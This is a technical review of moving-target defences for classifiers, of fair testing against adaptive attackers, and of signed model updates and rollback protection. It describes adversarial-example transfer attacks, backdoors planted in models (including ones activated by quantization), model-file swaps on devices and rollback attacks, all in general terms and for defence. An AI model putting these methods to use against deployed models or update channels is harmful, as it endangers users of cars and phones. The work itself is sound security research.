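### Fixing the random choices in advance

A device can combine several randomly chosen models and still give the same answer each time an input is repeated. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) make the random choices once, before deployment, and then take a majority vote over the resulting models. They prove that, with enough models, the vote keeps much of the randomised classifier's robustness. The vote's error under attack is at most slightly more than the share of inputs on which the best attack misleads the randomised classifier at least nearly half the time. That share can be about twice the randomised classifier's average error.

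The theorem assumes two classes and a finite set of possible changes to each input. If the set has |*A*| members, the required number of classifiers is

(100/*η*²) · log(|*A*|/*δ*),

where *η* sets how close to one half counts as "close", and *δ* is the allowed chance that the random choices turn out badly. For a CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 colour values can each move up to 8 steps in either direction, with *η* = 0.1, this comes to about 87 million classifiers. No phone or car could run that many, so the practical case rests on experiments.

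Ahmadi and colleagues trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed set of random filters, and compared their majority vote with a vote over 30 fresh random draws from an existing defence. Accuracy under projected gradient descent was 63.0% for the fixed networks and 62.5% for the fresh draws, so fixing the random choices did not visibly reduce accuracy. However, both systems did better against AutoAttack, which is normally a stronger test, so the attacks may not have been well suited to these defences.

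On a deployed device, the fixed vote amounts to one larger model, which an attacker can extract and study. It solves the problem of repeated attempts within a renewal period, but the maker still has to replace it before the attacker finishes studying it.

### Is one success enough?

Whether randomness helps the defender depends on what the attacker needs and how freely they can retry. A thief with a stolen phone needs to fool its face-recognition lock only once. If the lock picks a new model for every attempt and allows unlimited attempts, the randomness helps the thief. A limit of five attempts removes most of that advantage, and if the lock keeps the same model between renewals, the thief gains nothing by showing the same altered face again.

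A car's camera captures the same sign in many video frames. Suppose a sticker has a 7.17% chance of misleading each new model and the car changes models with every frame. If one misread frame is enough to make the car brake, the attacker has about a 52% chance of causing this over ten frames. If the car acts only when at least six of the ten frames are misread as the same wrong sign, the chance is around 2 in 100,000. Both figures assume that the errors are independent. A sticker that misleads most of the models would reach the six-frame threshold almost every time.

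Variation between cars has a similar effect. Imagine that 1,000 cars pass a sign with a sticker that has a 7% chance of misleading any given model. If all the cars run the same new model, there is a 7% chance that they all misread the sign and a 93% chance that none do. If every car has a different model and the errors are independent, about 70 cars will misread it, and at least one almost certainly will. The expected number of errors is the same in both cases. Variation protects against an attacker who wants to stop a whole fleet at once, but it helps one who wants a single crash and doesn't care which car is involved.

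Each new model gives old stickers another chance to work, which also limits how often a maker should replace the model. Suppose that voting has reduced *t* to 0.001, the attacker always needs ten days to build a fresh attack, and old stickers stay on the signs. Replacing the model every nine days or every day gives the same long-run success rate, 0.1%. But over a year, the chance that a given sticker works on at least one model is up to 4% with nine-day renewal and up to 31% with daily renewal. Nine-day renewal therefore looks better, but if the attacker needs only three days, they will have an up-to-date attack two thirds of the time.

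## How well do these defences hold against attackers who expect the model to change?

Most of these defences do noticeably worse against an attacker who has prepared for the change. DeepMTD, which takes a vote among retrained copies of a base model, stopped 98.9% of attacks built on the old road-sign classifier but only 72% of attacks built on imitations of the new classifiers. On malware detectors, attackers without inside knowledge evaded some moving-target defences more than 90% of the time. The evidence is uneven because some tests used unprepared attackers and others did not change the models.

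### What stays the same when the model changes

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and tunes the attack against the defended system. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which describes protecting Google's language models from malicious instructions hidden in the material they process, reports that many academic tests leave this attacker out. Tests with this omission overstate how well a defence protects the model.

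A test that uses only attacks built against the old model measures how quickly those attacks stop working. This matters for adversarial stickers already placed on road signs. But an attacker who expects the model to change will build new attacks using the parts of the defence that stay the same. In DeepMTD, these are the base model, the training data and the retraining procedure. In Sardino, it is the weight generator. In a fixed-pool defence, they are the entire pool of models and the selection rule. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a tester should assume that the attacker has all of the unchanged parts of the defence being tested.

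Recent work doesn't always meet that standard. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* criticises static defences for failing against adaptive attackers. Its strongest design, which renews the pool of detectors and changes the electrical properties of the transmission lines, detects over 99% of attacks. But the paper assumes the attacker knows only the old base model and the old line settings.

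### Attackers who imitate the defence

Song and colleagues gave DeepMTD a harder test in the journal version of their paper. The attacker has the base model and the training data, but not the random numbers used in the victim's car. The attacker therefore follows DeepMTD's own procedure to make 20 fork models, then looks for the altered image *x*′ that minimises

*D*(*x*, *x*′) + *c* · Σ *L*ₖ(*x*′).

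*D* is the size of the change to the original image *x*. *L*ₖ is high while the *k*th fork model does not output the attacker's chosen label, and *c* balances the two terms. The Gmail researchers used a similar approach. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on the base model, tried on a new model | 6.72 | 17.3 | 7.17 |
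| Built on 20 imitations, tried on a new model | 38 | 52 | 51 |
| Built on 20 imitations, tried on the same 20 | 50.25 | 57.15 | 52 |

On road signs, the attack misled an unfamiliar model about as often as it misled the models it was built on. Keeping the new weights secret therefore gave a single model almost no extra protection. Most of the remaining resistance came from how hard it is to find one small change that misleads many models.

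The full defence, with its vote and alarm, did better. With 20 fork models and an alarm at any disagreement, it flagged 94% of these attacks on road signs. The test used 100 images, so about six attacks went unnoticed, and the vote classified only one of those correctly. The 72% successful defence rate comes from a less sensitive alarm, with about 2% false alarms. Training every new model from scratch raised that rate to 99%, but it produced 4% false alarms and needed much more computation. The attacker appears to have kept using fork models in that test, so an attacker who also trained from scratch might succeed more often. The attacker also still looked for the smallest change that worked, and larger changes tend to transfer better.

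Song and colleagues also tried a universal perturbation, which adds the same pattern to every image. It misled the base model on 38% of road signs and a new model on 37%, so replacing the model gave almost no extra protection. The vote and a human check raised the successful defence rate to 84%, with a 5% false alarm rate, but 62% of the attacks would have failed without any defence.

### A stolen ensemble and a stolen generator

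The tests of Sardino measure the benefit of renewing the classifiers separately from the benefit of having them vote. Song and colleagues first assumed that the attacker had stolen the classifiers in use. Voting alone stopped only 48% of attacks built on those classifiers at a false alarm rate of 1.1%, and 63% at 5.2%.

They then assumed that the attacker had only the weight generator, used it to make a separate set of classifiers, and built attacks on those. The successful defence rates were much higher than 48% and 63%, especially when the maker had trained the generator alongside an attack network. Renewal helps here, because the two attackers differ only in whether they hold the actual classifiers or imitations.

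The test of Sardino may still underestimate an attacker who has the generator. Such an attacker could make a thousand classifiers in a tenth of a second and look for a change to the input that misleads most of them. A stronger test would keep adding imitation classifiers, as the Gmail tests did, until the attacker's success rate stopped rising.

Stealing the generator may also be easier than the paper suggests. Its example is an attacker who tricks employees at the car factory, but every car has to carry the generator to produce new classifiers. Unless secure hardware protects the generator, an attacker could buy one car and extract the file. Stealing the classifiers in use is much harder if they last only one camera frame, but easier if the car renews them nightly, which the paper suggests to save computing power.

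### Rashid and Such's tests on malware detectors

The broadest independent comparison covers malware detection. Rashid and Such tested DeepMTD, Morphence, MTDeep and their own StratDef. They compared these with majority voting, veto voting (which reports malware if any model does) and a single adversarially trained network. The data came from two collections of Android apps, DREBIN and AndroZoo, and a collection of Windows programs, SLEIPNIR. The attacks started from about 230 malware samples from each collection.

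The black-box attacker in these tests sees only the system's answers. The grey-box attacker also has the training data and knows how the detector represents programs, but does not know its models or settings. Neither knows that the target is a moving-target defence, so both are weaker than Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

Each attacker tried a transfer attack and a query attack. In the transfer attack, the attacker altered malware to mislead a surrogate model, then tried it on the real system. Earlier strategies used one or several neural networks as surrogates. Rashid and Such used four different kinds of model and kept only the altered samples that misled at least three. In the query attack, the attacker added features of harmless programs to the malware until the system accepted it. The grey-box attacker began with the features most common in harmless programs, while the black-box attacker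 chose features at random.

The table gives average evasion rates in per cent, with the highest in brackets. The query averages include the three comparison systems.

| Attack | DREBIN | AndroZoo | SLEIPNIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box transfer, all strategies | 56 (96.3) | 50.3 (96.1) | 12.9 (42.3) |
| Black-box query | 72 (99) | 90.3 (100) | 69 (91) |
| Grey-box query | 84.6 (99) | 79.6 (100) | 91 (94) |

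The new transfer strategy produced the three highest transfer rates. On the Android collections, it evaded most systems at least 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for the earlier strategies. The largest gain was over 50% according to the paper's abstract, but up to 50% according to its introduction. 100 or fewer queried samples were enough for the attacker to train effective surrogates.

The transfer rate counts only altered samples that had already misled the surrogates, so a rate of 96% does not mean that 96% of all malware got through. Discarding unpromising samples raises the rate. It therefore suits the case of an attacker who can choose which malware to release, but it overstates the risk from any particular piece of malware.

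The defences also differed widely. The black-box transfer attack succeeded about 1% of the time against Morphence on Windows and less than 1% against StratDef on AndroZoo, but query attacks succeeded far more often in both cases. Windows was generally harder to attack because the attacker could add features but not remove them. Veto voting often resisted attacks best but raised many more false alarms. StratDef did well overall, but this result deserves some caution because the testers designed StratDef.

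### Recognising the defence from outside

An outsider can often tell whether a defence switches between models by sending it the same input repeatedly. When Rashid and Such sent each sample 100 times, StratDef's outputs varied, while those of DeepMTD and MTDeep hardly changed. MTDeep's calculated best strategy was to use one model all the time, so it never switched.

The researchers then sent a single sample to Morphence 10,000 times. The output differed from its usual answer between about 3,000 and 5,000 queries, and again between 7,000 and 8,000. These changes suggest that Morphence renews its pool every 1,000 queries, which was the actual setting. An attacker who knows this can finish a query attack before the next renewal. Renewal may also change little, since seven of the ten pools gave this sample the same answer.

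Rashid and Such recommend that designers assume such settings will leak, use different model families, and avoid basing renewal only on the number of queries. They also suggest adding a monitor that detects suspicious sequences of queries, but an attacker who owns the device may be able to disable the monitor or reset its memory.

### Did the models change during the tests?

Ryan and colleagues dispute how much these results prove. They say it is unclear how often, if at all, Rashid and Such refreshed DeepMTD's models. They also object that the study tested the original version of each design and left out much-improved ones such as Sardino, as well as recent malware work such as MTDroid.

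The first criticism is justified. Rashid and Such list DeepMTD's number of models, disturbance strength and alarm threshold, but not how often it renewed its models. They found that its answers barely varied and suggested that it might not be regenerating its models effectively. They blame the design, which makes new models only when the device is idle. But a test program that sends queries continuously may never leave the device idle, as a car is most nights. Their DeepMTD results are best read as applying to a fixed vote among 20 fork models.

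The same doubt does not apply to the other three defences. Morphence's answers changed, which shows that it did renew its pool, and MTDeep and StratDef have fixed pools, with nothing to renew. Renewal still did little to stop the query attacks on Morphence. The attacker could send at most 500 queries per sample and usually needed far fewer, so the attack finished before the model changed, which is a weakness of Morphence's setting.

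Timing partly explains the missing designs, since Rashid and Such first released the study in February 2023, before MTDroid appeared. Morphence-2.0 was already available, but they did not test it. That omission limits what the study can establish about refreshing defences in general, without weakening the results for the designs they did test.

Neither side discusses how switching from road signs to malware affects DeepMTD. The defence benefits when misled models give different wrong answers. Road signs come in dozens of classes, but a malware detector has only two possible answers, so all the misled models give the same wrong one. A poor result on malware may therefore exaggerate DeepMTD's weakness on road signs.

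### Earlier defences that relied on randomness

Researchers had already seen randomised defences fail in this way. Some of these defences rotate, rescale or otherwise alter each image at random before classifying it. Attackers usually respond by averaging the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated attacks on five such defences without the averaging and still succeeded 96.1% to 100% of the time. One of the attacks had originally used 30,000 gradient calculations, but 200 were enough. An attack that takes many small steps uses a new random draw at each step, so it averages over them anyway.

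Gao and colleagues also show, in a simplified setting, that restoring accuracy removes the protection. Each input is a number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier goes by the sign of the number. Without a defence, the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct when an attacker can shift them by *ε* is

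Φ(1 − *ε*)/Φ(1),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The defence adds a random number centred on 1. If that number also has a standard deviation of 1 and *ε* is 0.5, the paper's formulas give the following results.

| Version | Correct without attack | Share of those that survive attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Random number added | 71% | 86% | 61% |
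| Classifier adjusted for the addition | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| Adjusted classifier, vote over many draws | 84% | 82% | 69% |

By the paper's measure, adding the defence improves robustness. But it also lowers accuracy, because the defence misclassifies many inputs even without an attack. When the classifier is adjusted and a vote is taken, accuracy recovers and the apparent gain in robustness disappears.

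Fork models go through similar steps of random disturbance, retraining to restore accuracy, and voting. The theorem concerns random changes to the input of one model, so it does not cover fork models, where retraining can also move the decision boundary. It does suggest why an attack on the average of many fork models might work against a new set.

Choosing at random among fixed models has a similar history. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found that the standard gradient attack was poorly suited to mixtures like the one Pinot and colleagues tested, and that an attack designed for such mixtures removed the gains. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that a second group broke the defence independently, and works out when such mixtures can still help. The theorem that a mixture can outperform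 a single classifier still holds, but the early experiments are no longer good evidence of a large benefit.

### Attackers who learn from a series of changes

A maker who keeps replacing a model also gives attackers a growing collection of old ones. *Post-breach Recovery* (2022) studies this problem for a server-hosted model that the owner replaces after each theft. Its system, Neo, makes the versions differ by adding a different selection of unrelated images to each one's training data. Even so, targeted attacks built on stolen versions succeeded 86.6% of the time against the next version, compared with 97.2% against the stolen ones.

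Neo therefore adds a filter that uses the stolen versions against the attacker. For an input *x* that the new model labels *y*, it calculates

Δ = max over *j* of [*L*(new model, *x*, *y*) − *L*(stolen model *j*, *x*, *y*)],

where *L* is the error a model assigns to that label. An ordinary image has a similar error on every version, so Δ is near zero. An adversarial example fits the stolen model unusually well, which makes Δ large, and the system flags it.

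A car maker that sends the same update to every customer could use a similar filter, since it knows which versions attackers might have. But each car would have to store the retired models and run them on every sign. The filter would be less useful against an attacker who makes imitations of the model, because the car would not have the imitations to compare.

Attackers can also learn from the effects of past changes. In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026), a power-grid operator alters the grid's settings to expose false measurements. The attacker trains a neural network on measurements collected after earlier changes and uses it to design false measurements that look normal. Detection fell as the attacker collected more data, most sharply when the operator chose each change by weighing its costs and benefits, because always picking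 the best move produces a pattern that an attacker can learn.

### What would a fair test include?

A fair test would use several attackers, each better prepared than the last. *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026), a study of hiding the network traffic patterns of small connected devices, uses five. Adapted to the road-sign classifier, they would be:

- an attacker who has studied only the original, undefended model
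- an attacker who has studied one fixed set of replacement models, tested on that set
- an attacker who knows the whole procedure and trains against models made with it
- the same attacker, tested after another renewal with no chance to adjust
- an attacker who updates the attack as each new model appears.

The published tests of DeepMTD and Sardino include attackers who know the procedure, but none who keeps learning as the model is repeatedly renewed. Testers should also allow each attacker larger changes to the image and more surrogate models until the attack's success rate levels off.

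Tests should cover a period of use as well as a fixed set of images. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, recommends feeding the system a continuous stream of inputs from adaptive attackers and measuring the detection rate, the accumulated harm and the system's long-term usefulness. Neo's designers propose counting how many stolen model versions a defence can withstand before attacks succeed more than 20% of the time. Either approach would show whether a defence fails after the first few renewals.

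Testers should also record when each model changed and how many queries each attack used, which would have settled the argument over DeepMTD. They should then run the same attacks with renewal switched off. If the attacks' success rate barely changes, the protection comes from voting or adversarial training, and the maker could keep that protection without replacing the model.

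## How can a device tell that a new model is genuine?

A device can check a digital signature on each new model, using a key the maker stored in the device beforehand. A valid signature shows that someone with the maker's signing key approved that exact file. The device must also check that the file is newer than the one it has, suits its hardware and stays unaltered after installation, though none of these checks shows that the model works well.

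A moving-target defence depends on checking that each new model is genuine, because whoever controls the update channel could otherwise install any model. Instead of putting stickers on stop signs, an attacker could send every car a classifier that reads the signs as speed limits, either always or only when a sign carries a certain mark. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rated 11 attacks on microcontrollers that run small models, using a standard ten-point severity scale. Attacks on model updates scored 7.5, the joint highest, while adversarial examples scored 4.2. Part of the gap comes from the survey's assumption that adversarial examples require physical access, whereas an attack on updates requires only a nearby network connection. Even so, a manufacturer that adds frequent updates to stop adversarial examples could create a worse problem.

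### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, such as 256 bits for SHA-256. Changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. To sign a file, the maker combines its hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't use that key to produce a new one.

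The maker puts the model's hash, *h*, into a manifest (a short description of the update) and signs the manifest. The device accepts the model only if

Verify(public key, *H*(manifest), signature) = true and *H*(received model) = *h*,

where *H* is the hash function. An attacker who alters the model fails the second test. If they also change *h* in the manifest to match, they fail the first. They would have to steal the private key, replace the public key stored in the device, or get around the check altogether.

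### From the maker to the car

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on such updates called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). Its overall design, RFC 9019, appeared in April 2021. The design is mainly for firmware, the software built into a device, but IETF's *A Firmware Update Architecture for IoT* (2021), a late draft of RFC 9019, notes that the design can also deliver arbitrary data, which would include a model file. Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz list what a manifest should contain and why in *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things (IoT)* (RFC 9124, January 2022). Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues define the manifest's exact format in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* (2026).

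The format is close to becoming a published standard. The IETF's steering group, the IESG, has approved it, and it joined the publication queue on 25 February 2025, according to the RFC Editor's *cluster info*. In early September 2026, the IETF's status page *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* still listed it as blocked. It was waiting for a companion document on managing updates, which the steering group had not yet approved.

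For the road-sign classifier, one update would go as follows:

1. The maker trains the new classifier, converts it to the format that the camera uses and tests the result.
2. A program computes the file's hash and writes the manifest, which also gives the file's size, its sequence number, the devices it is for and where to store it.
3. The maker signs the manifest and uploads it to a server with the model.
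4. The car fetches the manifest and checks the signature before reading anything else, so that a malformed manifest from a stranger can't exploit a bug in the software that reads it.
5. The car compares the sequence number with that of its current model, and the vendor and device class with its own.
6. The car downloads the model and checks its size and hash.
7. The car writes the model into a spare storage slot, so that a power failure leaves the old one intact.
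8. At the next start, the car repeats the checks and switches to the new model.

Each check stops a different attack or mistake.

| Check | What it stops |
|---|---|
| Signature on the manifest | Someone forges an update or edits a genuine one |
| Sequence number | Someone resends an old model with known weaknesses |
| Vendor and device class | Someone sends a genuine model made for a different device |
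| Size | Someone sends an oversized file to fill the device's storage |
| Hash of the new model | Someone swaps or damages the model on the server or on its way |
| Hash of the current model | The device applies a partial update to the wrong starting file |

A device doesn't have to trust the server or the network, because the maker signs each update. According to the format specification by Moran and colleagues, someone who breaks into the server can at most stop updates from arriving. Low-power networks also have to avoid wasting energy on bad data. In *Reliable Firmware Updates for the Information-Centric Internet of Things*, Gündoğan, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) split each update into small pieces and discard tampered ones before they spread from device to device.

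A maker needs to define the device class more carefully for a model than for ordinary firmware. RFC 9124 suggests deriving the class from details such as the product name, hardware revision and library versions. But a camera sold in Germany may have the same hardware as one sold in the United States, and a correctly signed American classifier would then install on the German camera and misread German signs. The RFC also allows classes narrower than hardware compatibility requires, so the maker can include the region.

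A maker who gives every car a different model also needs a different manifest for each car, because the format requires one manifest to produce the same result on every device. The maker can include the car's identifier in its manifest, but devices can no longer pass the same file to one another. Gündoğan and colleagues prepare one file per device class partly so that the network can store copies along the way.

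### Why one signing key is not enough

If the maker signs everything with one key, anyone who steals it can send every car a model that the car will accept. Frequent updates make theft more likely. A company that signs one release a year can keep the key in a safe, but one that signs every night will be tempted to keep it on a server connected to the internet.

The Update Framework (TUF), which Justin Samuel, Nick Mathewson, Justin Cappos and Roger Dingledine described in 2010, limits the damage by dividing the work among four roles with separate keys:

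- The root keys sign a list of the keys that devices should trust for each role.
- The targets keys sign the hashes and sizes of approved files.
- The snapshot key signs a list of the current versions of those approvals, which stops an attacker from combining parts of different releases.
- The timestamp key signs a short statement of which snapshot is the latest. The maker renews this statement often, so that a device notices if someone is withholding updates.

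The maker can keep the root and targets keys offline and leave the other two on a server. Someone who breaks into the server can then hold back updates but can't approve a new model.

For the most important roles, TUF can require signatures from several keys. Suppose the maker has three root keys, any two of which are enough, and each has a 5% chance of being stolen over the life of the product. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

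3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%,

compared with 5% for a single key. Requiring all three would lower the risk further, but losing one key would then stop the maker from changing the trusted keys. The calculation fails if the keys are not really independent, for instance because one employee holds all three.

TUF's signed files also expire, the timestamp after perhaps a day and the root list after perhaps a year. Expiry limits how long an attacker can present an old file as current, but only if the device knows the date. RFC 9124 therefore makes expiry optional and recommends it only where the device has a secure source of time. It also advises against an expiry date on the last update for a discontinued product.

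If a targets key is stolen, the maker publishes a new root list that names a replacement. If the root keys themselves change, enough of the old ones and enough of the new ones must sign the list. Devices accept these lists one version at a time, so a car that has been off the road for two years can work through the ones it missed. If a thief has enough root keys to sign a list, the maker can no longer rely on remote recovery and may have to recall the cars to a garage. SUIT has a simpler option, in which the device uses a stored long-term key to verify a second key that signs the manifests. The maker can then change the second key without changing the device.

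Uptane, first presented in 2016, adapts TUF to cars, which contain dozens of small computers from different suppliers. It uses an image repository, which lists every approved file and relies on offline keys, and a director repository, which selects the files each car should install. The director's keys are online because it has to respond to individual cars. A computer that performs full verification installs a file only if both repositories list it with the same hash and size. An attacker who takes over the director can therefore select the wrong approved files but can't add their own. Uptane also permits partial verification, in which the weakest computers check only the director's signature and leave the rest to the car's main computer, but a camera that reads stop signs should perform full verification.

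This separation is awkward for a maker who wants a different model in every car, because the maker has to approve each file with the offline keys. If the server could generate and approve models by itself, someone who broke into it could do the same. The maker could instead generate the next batch in advance, put all the hashes in one list and sign the list offline. One signature would cover a million models, and with TUF the maker can split a long list so that each car downloads only the part it needs.

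### Models that the signature does not cover

To tell that a new model is genuine, the app has to check a signature on the model itself. An Android app's own signature covers the whole package, including any model inside, but not a file the app downloads later, and such downloads are the most convenient way to run a moving-target defence on phones. A secure connection shows that the file came from the right server, but not that the maker approved it.

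The same gap can appear on smaller devices. *Integration of TinyML and LargeML* (2025), a survey, distinguishes firmware updates, which replace all the software including the model, from updates that replace only the model. In *Device management and network connectivity as missing elements in TinyML landscape*, Szydlo and Nagy (2023) used firmware updates for a small motion sensor, so the model was part of the image handled by MCUboot, a secure startup program. Sending only the model saves bandwidth, but the developer then has to arrange for the model to be checked.

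Converting a model for phones, or quantizing it, also changes the file's hash, so the original signature is no longer valid. The maker has to sign the converted file, and should test that file too. Huang and colleagues, in their review of mobile AI, describe an attack by Ma and others that hides a backdoor in a full-precision model. The backdoor does nothing until the standard conversion to 8 bits rounds the weights and activates it. A maker who tested only the original would then sign a converted model with an active backdoor that the tests had missed.

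Some devices convert a new model themselves, for example to suit their graphics processor. RFC 9124 allows the manifest to include the expected hash of the converted model, which works if the conversion always produces identical bytes. Otherwise, the device has to protect the converted model with its own key. A model that the device has trained has no maker's signature.

A signature doesn't hide the model either. Huckelberry and colleagues warn that an eavesdropper can copy an update sent unencrypted. Under SUIT, the maker encrypts the file with a random key and delivers that key separately to the devices that need it. This gives little protection if the maker sends every car the same model, because an attacker can still extract it from their own car. Encryption is much more useful when each car has its own model and decryption key, because the attacker's car can't decrypt a model meant for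 another car.

### Signing models for other developers

Many makers start from a model that someone else trained, so they also need to know where it came from. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models, developed with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. A large model often consists of many files, including weights, settings and vocabulary. The tool hashes each file, signs the list of hashes and stores the signature separately, so it works with any model format. OpenSSF published a specification for these signatures in June 2025. NVIDIA had begun signing the models in its catalogue in March 2025.

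The tool can use ordinary keys or Sigstore, a service that removes the need to store a signing key for years. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate valid for about ten minutes. A public log records the signature, so a company can watch for signatures that someone else makes in its name.

OpenSSF's signatures work well for a developer who downloads a model to a computer. They show who signed which files, but not whether a newer version exists or whether the model suits a particular camera. A car maker could use them to check a base model before adapting it, then sign the finished classifier for its cars under SUIT or Uptane.

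### Tampering after installation

If a device checks a model only when installing it, an attacker who can later write to the device's storage can still replace the model. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 38,387 apps and extracted 89 models, mostly from two standard folders in the app packages. They showed how to make backdoored copies of such models that could replace the originals.

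Researchers have found several ways to alter a finished model:

- DeepPayload adds a branch to the model's computation graph, the map of which calculation follows which. The branch looks for a trigger in the image and, if it finds one, overrides the answer.
- BARWM, the attack by Wei and colleagues, leaves the graph alone. It rebuilds the model in a form that allows training, teaches it to respond to a message hidden invisibly in an image, and converts it back.
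- TYPHON rewrites selected weights directly, without any training, and can either reduce accuracy or create a backdoor.

BARWM succeeded 12.5% more often than DeepPayload on models from real apps and preserved more of their normal accuracy. Its triggers may be hard to use on a road because they are faint changes spread across a digital image. The harder part for all three attacks is getting the altered model onto someone else's device. Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker can make the swap, and Huang and colleagues consider modified apps impractical and detectable once the genuine ones are on users' phones.

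Checking the graph for extra branches would reveal DeepPayload but not BARWM or TYPHON. A hash check each time the device loads the model would catch all three, because any altered byte changes the hash. The device should copy the file into memory, then check and run that copy. Otherwise, an attacker could change the file after the device checks it but before the device runs it.

The check also has to cover more than the weights. Huang and colleagues describe an attack by Sang and others that changes only the code that resizes, rotates or recolours the image before classification. Editing the list of labels could be just as harmful. If someone swapped the entries for "stop" and "speed limit 80", the weights would still match their signed hash.

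An attacker who can modify the software might remove the check. Secure boot makes this harder with a chain of checks, in which code fixed permanently in the chip by the manufacturer checks the startup program, which checks the operating system, which checks the application. The application must then check the model, a step developers can easily miss when they treat the model as data. Checking a signature at every start may use too much energy on a small device, so SUIT lets the startup program check the signature once and add its own authentication code that is faster to check, provided it can keep the key for that code secret.

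A trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor, can hold the keys and check the new model even if an attacker controls the rest of the device. Huckelberry and colleagues note that many microcontrollers lack one.

Remote attestation lets the maker check remotely which startup software and model a car has loaded. The maker's server sends the car a random number. A protected component in the car signs that number together with hashes of the startup software and the loaded model, and the server compares the hashes with the expected ones. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. This is more reliable than having the device report a version number, as Szydlo and Nagy's sensor does, because altered software could report any version. But attestation usually covers what the device loaded, so it can miss changes made later in memory.

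The IESG's *Protocol Action* notice of December 2025 approved a related SUIT standard for secure reports on the results of each installation step. A maker running a moving-target defence could use these reports to tell which cars still have the old model.

### The cost of checking

These checks use little of a car's or phone's resources but a noticeable share of a microcontroller's. RIOT is an open-source operating system for small devices, and RIOT-ML extends it to run and update models. Huckelberry and colleagues report that the network software, SUIT and cryptography in RIOT-ML take up about 55 KB of storage, roughly 3% to 5% of the 1 to 2 MB on the survey's example microcontroller boards. The signature adds very little. In *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices*, Banegas, Zandberg and colleagues (2021) measured a RIOT update with 52,485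 bytes of firmware, a 419-byte manifest and a 64-byte signature.

Signatures that resist quantum computers demand more of a device's resources. A large enough quantum computer could work out the private keys behind today's common signatures and use them to forge new ones. Cars and sensors may stay in use for well over a decade, and the maker may be unable to replace their keys or checking software safely once such a computer exists. Banegas and colleagues compared Ed25519, a common current scheme, with three quantum-resistant schemes on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller.

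| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Program code (KB) | Time to check (ms) | Memory to check (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 13.9 | 40 | 1.9 |
| Falcon | 897 | 666 | 57.6 | 15 | 4.7 |
| Dilithium | 1,312 | 2,420 | 26.7 | 23 | 19.5 |
| LMS | 60 | 4,756 | 12.9 | 123 | 1.6 |

Two of the quantum-resistant schemes were faster to check than Ed25519, so the main drawbacks are higher storage and memory use and longer signatures. For the study's firmware updates of about 50 KB, the new signatures increased the data to send by 1.1% for Falcon, 4.3% for Dilithium and 9% for LMS. A classifier's weights may take up several megabytes, and even the LMS signature would add only about 0.1% to a 5 MB file.

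Falcon's program is probably larger than necessary, because it includes code for making signatures, which a device doesn't need. On another microcontroller, a version that only checks signatures took 11.1 KB. The Dilithium figures are low because they are for a version that saves time and memory by storing calculations based on one particular public key. This would make a stolen key harder to replace. The ordinary version needed 36 KB of memory for each check. The American standards agency NIST adopted a version of Dilithium as a standard in August 2024, under the name ML-DSA.

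Each LMS key can make only a fixed number of signatures, which matters when updates are frequent. A key is built on a tree, and a tree of height 5, the smallest standard size, allows 2⁵ = 32 signatures, enough for 32 weeks if the maker signs one model a week. Two layers of such trees allow 1,024. The maker must also never use the same part of a tree twice, because reuse could let an attacker forge a signature. Banegas and colleagues argue that this is manageable for updates, since makers already number their releases. It would be harder for a maker who signed a separate manifest for every car.

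### A genuine model can still be bad

A valid signature shows only that someone with the right key signed the file. In 2017, attackers broke into the systems of the company that made CCleaner, a popular PC clean-up program, and added malware to a release before the company signed it. The release had a valid signature, and more than two million people installed it. An attacker who added mislabelled photographs to the training data for a road-sign classifier could similarly get a backdoored model signed without access to the signing key.

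Even without an attacker, a maker could correctly sign and deliver an update like those Angioni and colleagues studied, which improve robustness overall but expose some images that were previously safe.

Requiring a second signature can help if it stands for a separate check. SUIT manifests can carry several signatures, so the training team could sign to confirm that it built the model, and an independent team could sign after testing the converted file. The car would refuse any model without both. It could also classify a few hundred stored photographs of signs before switching to the new model, which would catch a damaged conversion or a model for the wrong country. Neither test is likely to find a well-made backdoor, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the testers don't know about.

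## Can an attacker restore an old model, block a new one, or learn from comparing versions?

An attacker can do all three if the device checks only signatures. A retired model's signature remains valid, so the device still accepts it. Signatures also don't prevent an attacker from blocking an update or comparing two versions. Protections against restoring old versions are well understood, but phone makers have often failed to use them. These protections also make it harder to recover from a faulty update.

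### Why a retired model is still dangerous

A rollback attack makes a device accept an older, validly signed version. The attacker needs only a copy of an update the maker once sent out, not the maker's signing key. With ordinary software, this matters when the old version has a known flaw. In a moving-target defence, the maker has to assume that attackers have studied every retired model, so an attacker could benefit from restoring any of them.

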